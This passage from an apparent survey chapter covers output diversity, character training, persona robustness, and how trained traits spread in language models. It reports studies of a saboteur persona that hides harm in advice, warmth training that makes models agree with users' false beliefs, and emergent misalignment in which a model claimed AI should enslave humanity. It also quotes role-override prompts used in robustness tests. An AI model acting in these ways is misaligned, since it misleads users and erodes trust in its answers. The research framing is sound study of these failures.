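Other methods try to recover some of the base model's range. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught a post-trained model to insert markers that start passages in a style closer to a base model's. Human raters found its stories more creative than the original model's in 70.3 per cent of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues a base model's pretraining on fiction, then restores its ability to follow instructions by adding back an adjustable share of the parameter changes from instruction tuning. A final round of reinforcement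 learning rewards variety across a group of stories.

### Training on a range of human answers

More variety is not always better if the aim is to reflect how people differ. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, therefore compared each model's variety with that of a human population. They used the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If a model gives answer $a$ with probability $q(a)$, this is:

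$$C(q) = \sum_a q(a)^2$$

Suppose people split evenly between yes and no, so two of them will give the same answer half the time. If a model says yes 90 per cent of the time, two of its answers will match with a probability of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Dividing 0.82 by 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied.

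Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution $p$ to the model's distribution $q$:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A divergence of 0.01, for example, allows a gap of at most 0.1. SFT reduces this divergence when its examples come from the human population, so a model that learns them well enough must approach human variety. SFT therefore does not have to narrow a model's answers.

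The team fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large social surveys. At the start, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10 per cent of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model away from the human level. The fourth model began close to it, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before recovering.

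On programming problems, the team measured how similar the programs were in structure. Two of the four models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level.

The ratio measures only the amount of variety, so a model whose answers are 90 per cent yes has the same collision probability as a public whose answers are 90 per cent no. The study also did not cover fiction. To apply the ratio there, a developer would need many human stories for each prompt and a good measure of how similar two stories are.

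### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling needs no training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, gives this sample prompt: "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A program then picks one joke at random, weighted by those probabilities, so a joke assigned 0.35 has a 35 per cent chance of being used. The method relies on the difference that Jang, Kim and Lee found between describing a range of answers and producing it through repeated requests. Even a model that always gives its most typical response may answer this prompt with five different jokes.

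The model has to write five answers for the user to get one, which matters little for jokes but more for long stories. The stated probabilities may also be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers, on questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possibilities with the plain request and 87 per cent with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model covered 92 per cent with the plain request and 94 per cent with verbalized sampling.

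### Keeping count of characters' names

Verbalized sampling treats each request separately, so a hundred lists of names can all include Elara. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, added a running count. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the characters, then suggests five sets of names with probabilities. A program checks how often each name appears in the model's usual stories and in the current batch, and takes the higher share as the name's score. It chooses set $i$ with a probability proportional to:

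$$\hat{p}_i\, e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability given in the model's output, $s_i$ is the total score of the names in the set, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a story has one character, and the output gives Elara a probability of 0.6 and Nadia 0.4. Elara accounts for 20 per cent of recent names, and Nadia is new. With $\lambda = 10$, Elara's chance of being chosen falls from 60 to 17 per cent. A stricter version rejects any set containing a name that accounts for 2 per cent or more of recent names, if an alternative is available.

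Across 20 models and four languages, the strict version reduced the average chance that two characters had the same name from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent. The placeholders and verbalized sampling achieved most of this reduction without the running count. The full method used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

Simpler instructions worked less well. Telling models to avoid clichéd names had no reliable effect. Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced repetition, but other names then became common, such as Hemlock in stories by Google's Gemma 3. The ban also led models to use more invented names. In English stories, the share of names that appeared in an official register fell from 52 to 20 per cent, compared with 44 per cent under the strict version of the new method.

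The method changes only names, so a story about a lighthouse keeper may have the same plot even if the keeper has a rarer name. Three readers, including the first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. When the strict version was compared with ordinary stories, most readers found its names more natural in 6 of the 8 comparisons that did not end in a tie. On creativity, most preferred the ordinary story in 7 of 10. Neither result is statistically significant, so the test does not show that readers notice an improvement.

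## How developers train a chosen personality

Ordinary preference training can give a model a manner that nobody planned. In character training, developers use a written description of the manner they want instead of relying on raters' tastes. Lambert, in the RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character*, defines character training as work on the manner of a response rather than its content. The two are hard to separate, because the published lists of traits include honesty and a willingness to disagree, which also affect what a model says.

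### From a list of traits to a trained model

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the training procedure the company first used on its Claude 3 models. The procedure adapts Constitutional AI, in which a model rather than a person judges answers against written principles.

1. Researchers write a list of traits in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear".
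2. Claude generates messages that users might send and that call for one of the traits.
3. With the traits in view, Claude writes several answers to each message.
4. Claude ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits.
5. Anthropic trains a reward model on these rankings and uses it to train Claude.

Suppose a user pastes in a slow first chapter and asks whether the novel is ready for publishers. One answer congratulates the user, and another suggests cutting the first three pages. The user might well give the first a thumbs-up, but the second fits the trait above better, so it ranks higher. The reward model learns from this ranking as it would from a human choice.

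No person rates the answers. Researchers still check how each trait changes the model's behaviour and adjust the list of traits, because the ranking depends on how the model interprets them. For example, if Claude ranked rude answers as the most honest, training would make it ruder.

### What the companies have published

In a 2024 post, Anthropic explained why it chose broad traits over particular opinions. It rejected training Claude to adopt each user's views, which it considered pandering, and training it to hold moderate views, which would still impose one outlook on everyone. It also rejected training Claude to deny having any views, because models pick up leanings in training and the denial would make them seem more objective than they are. Other traits concern what Claude is, including having no body, and wanting a warm relationship with users while making clear that it can't develop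 lasting feelings for them.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution*. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe a character with intellectual curiosity, warmth, playful wit and directness that adapts its tone to the occasion but keeps the same values. They explain their reasons at length because they believe narrow rules can teach the wrong lesson. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn to act as though protecting itself mattered more than the person it is talking to.

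Anthropic has also changed its position on whether Claude should share its opinions. In 2024 it wanted Claude to be honest about its leanings even when the user disagreed. Askell and colleagues now want Claude by default to withhold its opinions on contested political topics such as abortion, though it may explain the arguments. The two positions are compatible if Claude declines to give an opinion without denying that it has one.

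The document is also training material. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses it to produce training data for later models: texts that help them learn its contents, conversations in which it might be relevant, suitable answers, and rankings of answers. Models can retain such material in detail. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on character, confirmed that the company had used that description in training.

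OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines rules that nobody outside the company can override with defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style are the easiest defaults to change, since a model may infer from context that a user wants something different. Truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction. A model may therefore joke with a user who jokes, but it shouldn't become less accurate. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, whereas Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude.

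Publishing a target lets outsiders check whether models meet it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72 per cent, GPT-5 Instant in 82 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. These totals combine tone with safety and accuracy, and older models were graded against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models from six developers, found inconsistencies of up to 20 per cent. In one case, GPT-4.1 was supposed to be "rationally optimistic" but gave a user unrealistic guarantees.

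Both companies leave out most of what another developer would need to reproduce their results. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately omits training recipes. Anthropic describes the steps of its character training but not how much data it uses, how it balances character against other training goals, or how Claude behaves with and without this training. It also does not widely publish some of its narrower training guidelines.

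Lambert, in Interconnects' *Character training*, writes that ChatGPT became noticeably more cheerful in February 2025, with more emoji and follow-up questions, and that OpenAI documented almost nothing about the change. He suggests that OpenAI may have been unable to measure the change precisely, moved too fast to document it, or wanted to stop competitors from copying it.

### An open version of the procedure

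Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first complete public implementation of character training in *Open Character Training*, with code, data and trained models. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and trained each towards 11 personas. These included pleasant personas, such as humorous, poetic and loving ones, and deliberately bad ones, such as a sycophant and a saboteur that hides harm in helpful-sounding advice. For each persona, the team wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements.

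The first training stage uses DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of requests in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same requests without the constitution. GLM's answers are used as the preferred ones and the small model's as the rejected ones. Since the two sets of answers come from different models, DPO may also pass on GLM's other habits, as it did with sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiments.

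In the second stage, the partly trained model writes its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 texts reinforces the character, including details that the constitution never mentioned. For instance, the nonchalant Llama expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The conversations were much more varied than the biographies, and the team found that this variety made the final model less repetitive.

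### Which traits a model chooses

Maiya and colleagues measured how training had changed a model's character by testing which traits it chose to adopt. They didn't ask the model to describe itself, because such reports match people's impressions poorly. A system prompt offered the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 such choices, the team calculated an Elo score for each trait, as chess organisations do for players. A trait that scores 100 points above another should be chosen in about 64 per cent of their pairings.

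Training raised the scores for desired traits and lowered those for opposing traits, even though the constitutions described only the desired ones. A loving character is unlikely to be arrogant, so this result fits the account of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training refines a character the model has already learned. The method also detected small differences between personas. The loving persona was gentler and more contemplative, while one devoted to human flourishing emphasized ethics more and was less sycophantic.

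Before training, Qwen tended to be formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between their rankings of traits from 0.44 to 0.87, so the three models ended up with much the same personality. Some of this agreement may come from their shared teacher, which was also the judge. The team acknowledges that relying on models as judges may make the results circular.

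### Training, system prompts and steering

Maiya and colleagues found that trained personas hold up better than prompted or steered ones. They added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 requests, then had a classifier guess the persona from each answer. Prompted personas often reverted to a generic helpful assistant, while steered personas held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

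In a second test, the original model gave an ordinary answer, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 if it identifies every persona correctly. The table also shows how often GLM 4.5 Air rated the fully trained model's answers as more coherent than those from the other two methods.

| Test | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
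| Persona recognised after DPO only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised after both stages (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The self-written material therefore helped the model keep a persona in a conversation that had started in another voice. Steering sometimes exaggerated the persona. When asked whether vaccines were just a way for doctors to make money, a Llama model steered to be sarcastic replied with capital letters and a very long hyphenated insult, while the one trained to be sarcastic made recognisable jokes. With Gemma, the advantage over a system prompt was small enough to be due to chance.

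Users don't always want a persona to persist. For example, someone may need a sarcastic assistant to be serious about a bereavement. This experiment used instructions to reveal the model's real identity, not to drop a particular tone, so the results don't show whether a trained persona can still adapt to such a request.

### Effects on general ability

Maiya and colleagues tested three personas on five standard benchmarks and concluded that only the saboteur lost any notable ability. With this persona, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4 to 53.9 per cent. The drop may reflect the saboteur's constitution, which encouraged misleading answers, more than a loss of knowledge.

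Their figures for the benign personas are less reassuring than that conclusion. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7 per cent to 47.9 with the flourishing persona and 47.4 with the loving one, drops several times the margin of error. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the same two versions gained more than 10 points. Llama scored slightly lower on all five tests with either persona. Character training changed most scores little, but it did affect ability. The team did not test programming or creative writing.

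### Training on the Big Five

Psychologists often describe personality with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to show high or low levels of each. They objected to the usual method, which gives a model a prompt such as "You are the life of the party". Such descriptions can refer to things that language models don't do, and they often come from the same questionnaires that researchers then use to test the result.

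The team wanted to base the traits on how people write. They fine-tuned five copies of a small Llama model, one per trait, on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their authors' personality scores. They then used each copy to influence the original model's choice of words. Before a model assigns probabilities to the next token, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. The method adds the two models' logits:

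$$z_{\mathrm{combined}} = z_{\mathrm{original}} + \gamma\, z_{\mathrm{expert}}$$

Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying the original probability by the expert's probability raised to the power $\gamma$, then rescaling. Suppose the original model assigns equal probability to "sure" and "no", and an expert in agreeableness assigns them 80 and 20 per cent. The combined probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent with $\gamma = 1$, and 94 and 6 per cent with $\gamma = 2$.

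The training data covered 10,000 social situations. Each had an opening line and ten replies, one for the high and one for the low level of each of five traits. In one situation, the highly open speaker is keen to get snacks, while the less open speaker would rather stick to the plan. Models then learned from these 100,000 exchanges through SFT or DPO. For DPO, the rejected reply showed the opposite level of the same trait.

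Li and colleagues report that training slightly outperformed prompting on two personality questionnaires. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged 5.0 on one questionnaire when prompted to show a high level of a trait and 1.6 when prompted to show a low one. After SFT, the averages were 5.0 and 1.3. In the 8-billion-parameter model, neither training method was consistently better than prompting. Questionnaires designed for people may be poor tests of a model. The trained models also still received a prompt naming the trait and its level, so the experiment doesn't show that the personality had become their default, as it had in Maiya and colleagues' work.

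The effects on reasoning were larger. The table shows the 70-billion-parameter model's average score across five kinds of test, including mathematics, common sense and social reasoning. The model scored 54.5 without any assigned personality.

| Trait | SFT, high | SFT, low | DPO, high | DPO, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 60.5 | 58.9 | 54.3 | 56.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 60.9 | 56.9 | 53.1 | 42.2 |
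| Extraversion | 60.0 | 61.1 | 47.5 | 60.2 |
| Agreeableness | 60.4 | 57.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Neuroticism | 58.7 | 61.2 | 36.9 | 57.5 |

Li and colleagues see a parallel with people, who tend to reason better if they are conscientious and worse if they are neurotic. But every SFT version, even the careless and anxious ones, beat the original model, so the traits can't explain most of the improvement. Nearly all of the improvement was on the common-sense tests.

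DPO separated the high and low versions much more, perhaps because it trains directly on the contrast between them. The highly neurotic version scored 22.1 on mathematics, and the calm one scored 62.5. Prompting alone produced almost as large a gap, 29.1 versus 61.8. A model that plays an anxious character may therefore do worse at mathematics even without being trained to play it, though the study doesn't establish why.

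### One default or several

Anthropic gives Claude a single character that adapts to the people it talks with. Askell told the publication Big Technology that this character was partly based on "a well-liked traveler" who adjusts to local customs without pandering. A single character is easier to study and makes the model's behaviour more predictable. But users who dislike it have to ask for something else, and Lambert argues that companies should make it easy for people to get exactly the personality they want.

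OpenAI has moved towards letting users choose ChatGPT's personality, and lists six alternatives to the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In one of its examples, a user is worried because someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied. The Efficient reply begins "You are assuming intent from silence", while the Friendly one says that the worry is "not a moral failing". The setting doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or its safety rules. It also doesn't carry over to every piece of writing, so someone who has chosen Cynical can still ask for a polite email.

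OpenAI introduced three of these options in November 2025. The company said they reflected how people already steered the model, according to The Independent's *OpenAI launches ‘Quirky’ new personality for ChatGPT*. A month later, it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. These controls let users undo some of the habits that preference training tends to create.

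The default still matters, because many people never open a settings menu. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI described the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful, while its current help page calls the default personality "clear and neutral". The company also keeps revising the underlying models, so a personality option can keep its name while the style it produces changes. In 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant to sound more natural and use fewer long bulleted lists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*.

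### When a familiar manner disappears

In August 2025, four months after the complaints about GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. Many users then complained that they had lost something they valued.

Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* on a study of this reaction led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. The team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates: the arrival of GPT-5, and the abrupt removal of erotic role-play from Replika, a companionship app, in February 2023. The share of negative posts rose from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum and from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika one. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

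About 15 per cent of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss, and about 20 per cent of the Replika posts that did, also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These percentages don't apply to all users, and the terms are not diagnoses. People who post on such forums are likely to be unusually heavy users, and the most upset among them may post more after an unwelcome update.

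The study can't isolate the effect of personality either, because Replika's users lost a feature and ChatGPT's users received a new model with different abilities as well as a different tone. It shows that people can become attached to a general-purpose assistant, though users reacted more strongly to the change in Replika, which was built for intimacy. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 beforehand, but this advance notice did not prevent the reaction from ChatGPT's users. In 2026 the company gave paying users 30 days' notice before removing GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice before removing o3.

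### The argument over engaging personas

Supporters of deliberate character training point out that a model will have some personality whether or not anyone chooses it. If developers write down the personality they want, outsiders can object to it and can tell intended habits from accidental ones. Anthropic also argues that good traits guide a model in situations its rules don't cover. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* raises the possibility that such training made Claude 3 Opus unusually well aligned, but its author considers the explanation incomplete.

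These arguments support choosing a character, but not necessarily a charming one. People can come to rely on a persona they enjoy talking to, and the company can change or withdraw it at will. De Freitas doesn't consider attachment harmful in itself, since it can give people a sense of security, but he warns that it leaves them vulnerable to the company's decisions. Training for warmth can have other drawbacks, including lower accuracy.

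Both companies say they don't want to hold users' attention for its own sake. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a flaw in a model's character. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and to encourage people who rely on it for emotional support to find other support too. OpenAI has pledged not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT unless it benefits the user, and in August 2026 it clarified its guidance on how models should relate to teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

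Outsiders can't easily check these promises without seeing the reward signals. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it encourages. The comparison with a friend also has limits, because a model's manner can change overnight for millions of people.

A neutral persona would reduce the risk of attachment, but someone who is frightened or grieving may find a strictly efficient answer cold and be less willing to take good advice from it. Boles cites a poll in which 27 per cent of Americans said they use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice. A developer could instead keep the default fairly plain, let users ask for more warmth, and test whether the warmer setting makes them more dependent or the answers less accurate.

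## How trained traits spread to other behaviour

A developer can reward a trait in one kind of conversation and later find it in others. A model uses the same parameters to write poems, fix programs and comfort people, so an update made for one purpose can change its answers elsewhere. Training on one behaviour may also strengthen a whole character that the model learned to associate with that behaviour in pretraining. Developers also reuse models' outputs as training data, which can pass a habit on to later models.

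### The goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins suggested including both words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52 per cent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

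Mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4, and staff found that many were in responses to users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its "goblin" mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

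The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had generated for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

Training applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning a goblin had quadrupled from 1 to 4 per cent, the share of other answers doing so might also have quadrupled, from 0.05 to 0.2 per cent.

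OpenAI also used model-generated answers as SFT examples, so answers from a model with the habit could reinforce it in further training. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. So OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. It also published a command that removes the instruction.

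Strong evidence points to the Nerdy reward as a cause, but OpenAI did not report training comparison models without that reward or without the recycled examples, so its account cannot show how much each contributed.

### When a habit stays in its setting

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version of the goblin case. They fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on answers that always contained the word "Goblin", using a different system prompt for each model, and then tested every model under the other prompts. They did the same for sycophancy, shorter reasoning and cheating on coding tests, training 120 models in total with 15 prompts.

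Habits trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while some trained under different prompts stayed mostly confined to them. Each habit's score is its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts, so a higher score means the habit spread less. A model that mentions goblins in 90 per cent of answers under its training prompt and an average of 30 per cent under the others would score 60.

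Before training, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. Prompts that moved it further tended to produce narrower habits, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The researchers conclude that a default persona underlies all the others, so changing it affects every setting.

To test whether closeness to the model's default explains the spread, researchers first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would without one. When they then taught it sycophancy under that prompt, the narrowness score was 5.6, compared with 26.0 without the initial training. For goblins, the score fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so closeness to the default is not the whole explanation. The Nerdy prompt described an AI mentor, which may have been close enough to ChatGPT's default for its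 habits to spread.

Developers can also try to contain a trait during training. Zhao and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from a reference persona, using the same Kullback-Leibler divergence as the penalty in RLHF. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty cut the rate of cheating from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

### Warmth and accuracy

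Training an assistant to be friendly might also change whether it corrects a mistake. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They used five models: two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and GPT-4o.

The team took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 answers to sound warmer without changing the meaning or facts. They used SFT to train the five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

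The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration or deference towards the model. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down wrote that the Earth was flat, and the warm model offered sympathy and agreed.

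Because fine-tuning can damage a model whatever tone it teaches, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a control. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broader tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had an effect similar to training for it, but weaker and less consistent.

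Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, objected that the study lacked a control trained on the original answers. They built a larger set of 15,870 shared ChatGPT conversations and trained three small models on either the original or the warm answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on three tests that both studies used.

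| Test | Llama, original answers | Llama, warm | Qwen, original answers | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, original answers | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| General knowledge | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medicine | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

The average loss was 6.3 points with the original answers and 5.9 with the warm ones, so the conversations themselves evidently caused most of the loss in these models. Shi and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

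The results from the two controls don't necessarily conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions only of their larger models, while Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters, which may lose more from any fine-tuning. A cold rewrite by GPT-4o may also be a better training example than the answer it replaced. Training large and small models on warm, cold and original answers would help to test both explanations.

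In their second experiment, Shi and colleagues found a larger effect of warmth than their title suggests. They wrote 4,803 examples closer to the tests, with either a warm tone throughout or a tone that suited the subject, such as a firm one for users who were wrong. Factual accuracy now changed little. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, models trained on the uniformly warm examples scored 15, 29 and 7 points lower than those trained on the adaptive ones. Both sets of examples answered the same prompts, so the difference probably comes from how the answers were written. A developer who wants a warm assistant should therefore include examples in which the assistant kindly disagrees with the user.

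### Persona vectors

Researchers can look for such side effects inside a model as well as in its answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, the kind of trait direction that Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed through Olmo 3's pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the method can start from nothing more than a description of a trait. The model answers questions under prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text:

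$$v = \bar{h}_{\mathrm{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\mathrm{opposite}}$$

Developers can add or subtract $v$ to adjust the trait. Later researchers extracted ten such vectors, for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait, and combined them to adjust several traits at once.

A persona vector can also help a developer to screen training data. The developer compares each example answer $y_i$ with the model's own answer $y_i'$ to the same prompt $x_i$, and averages the difference along the direction:

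$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} \cdot \big(h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, y_i')\big)$$

If the training answers average 3 along a sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 1, the difference of 2 means training will probably make the model more sycophantic. Averaging over thousands of examples might reveal a tendency too weak to notice in any one of them, like the one Blank and colleagues found in Olmo 3's preference data.

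To prevent the shift, a developer can subtract the vector when people use the model, or add it during training. Adding the vector already makes the undesirable answers more likely, so training doesn't need to change the parameters as much in that direction. The developer stops adding the vector after training, which leaves the model closer to its original character.

Some of these directions become usable earlier in pretraining than others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took a sycophancy direction from a base model trained on 210 billion tokens and used it to raise a post-trained Olmo 3 model's sycophancy score by 16 points. Malice directions did not have a consistently significant effect until the base model had been trained on about 2.9 trillion tokens.

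### One behaviour as evidence of a character

Training a model on a narrow task can produce traits that seem unrelated to it. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, which it then did more than 80 per cent of the time. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

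The persona selection model, the account by Marks and colleagues in which post-training refines one of the many characters learned in pretraining, offers an explanation. Training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who slips flaws into code without being asked may be malicious, so training strengthens that possibility along with others, such as incompetence or sarcasm. Bayes' rule gives an idealised version of this reasoning:

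$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the initial weight of character $c$, and $P(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that this character answers request $x$ with $y$. Suppose a malicious character starts with a weight of 1 per cent and a well-meaning one with 99 per cent, and the malicious one is ten times as likely to write the flawed code. One example of flawed code raises the malicious character's weight to about 9 per cent, and a second raises it to about 50 per cent.

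Under this formula, insecure code is weak evidence about character if the user asked for it, because a well-meaning programmer might write it too. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broader misalignment, even though the code is the same. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

Harmless details can spread in the same way. After training on archaic names for birds, a model answered other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century, and in one case said that the United States had 38 states. In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, guive suggests that Claude acquired its tastes this way. Anthropic probably never chose a favourite café for it, but people who speak of "human flourishing" tend to share other preferences, and a model can learn those associations from pretraining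 text. This is a plausible explanation of Claude's answers, but guive does not test it.

More direct evidence comes from inside GPT-4o models with emergent misalignment, where researchers found a feature they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. Fine-tuning had apparently made the model rely more on a feature it already had.

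### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant's place among these characters. They asked Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 models to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each. They averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the mean across roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers:

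$$a = \bar{h}_{\mathrm{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\mathrm{roles}}$$

This direction, called the assistant axis, closely matched the main way the roles differed, and the ordinary assistant was near one end of that range.

Moving a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt an assigned role as its identity. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and maker, but after this shift it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Larger shifts often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

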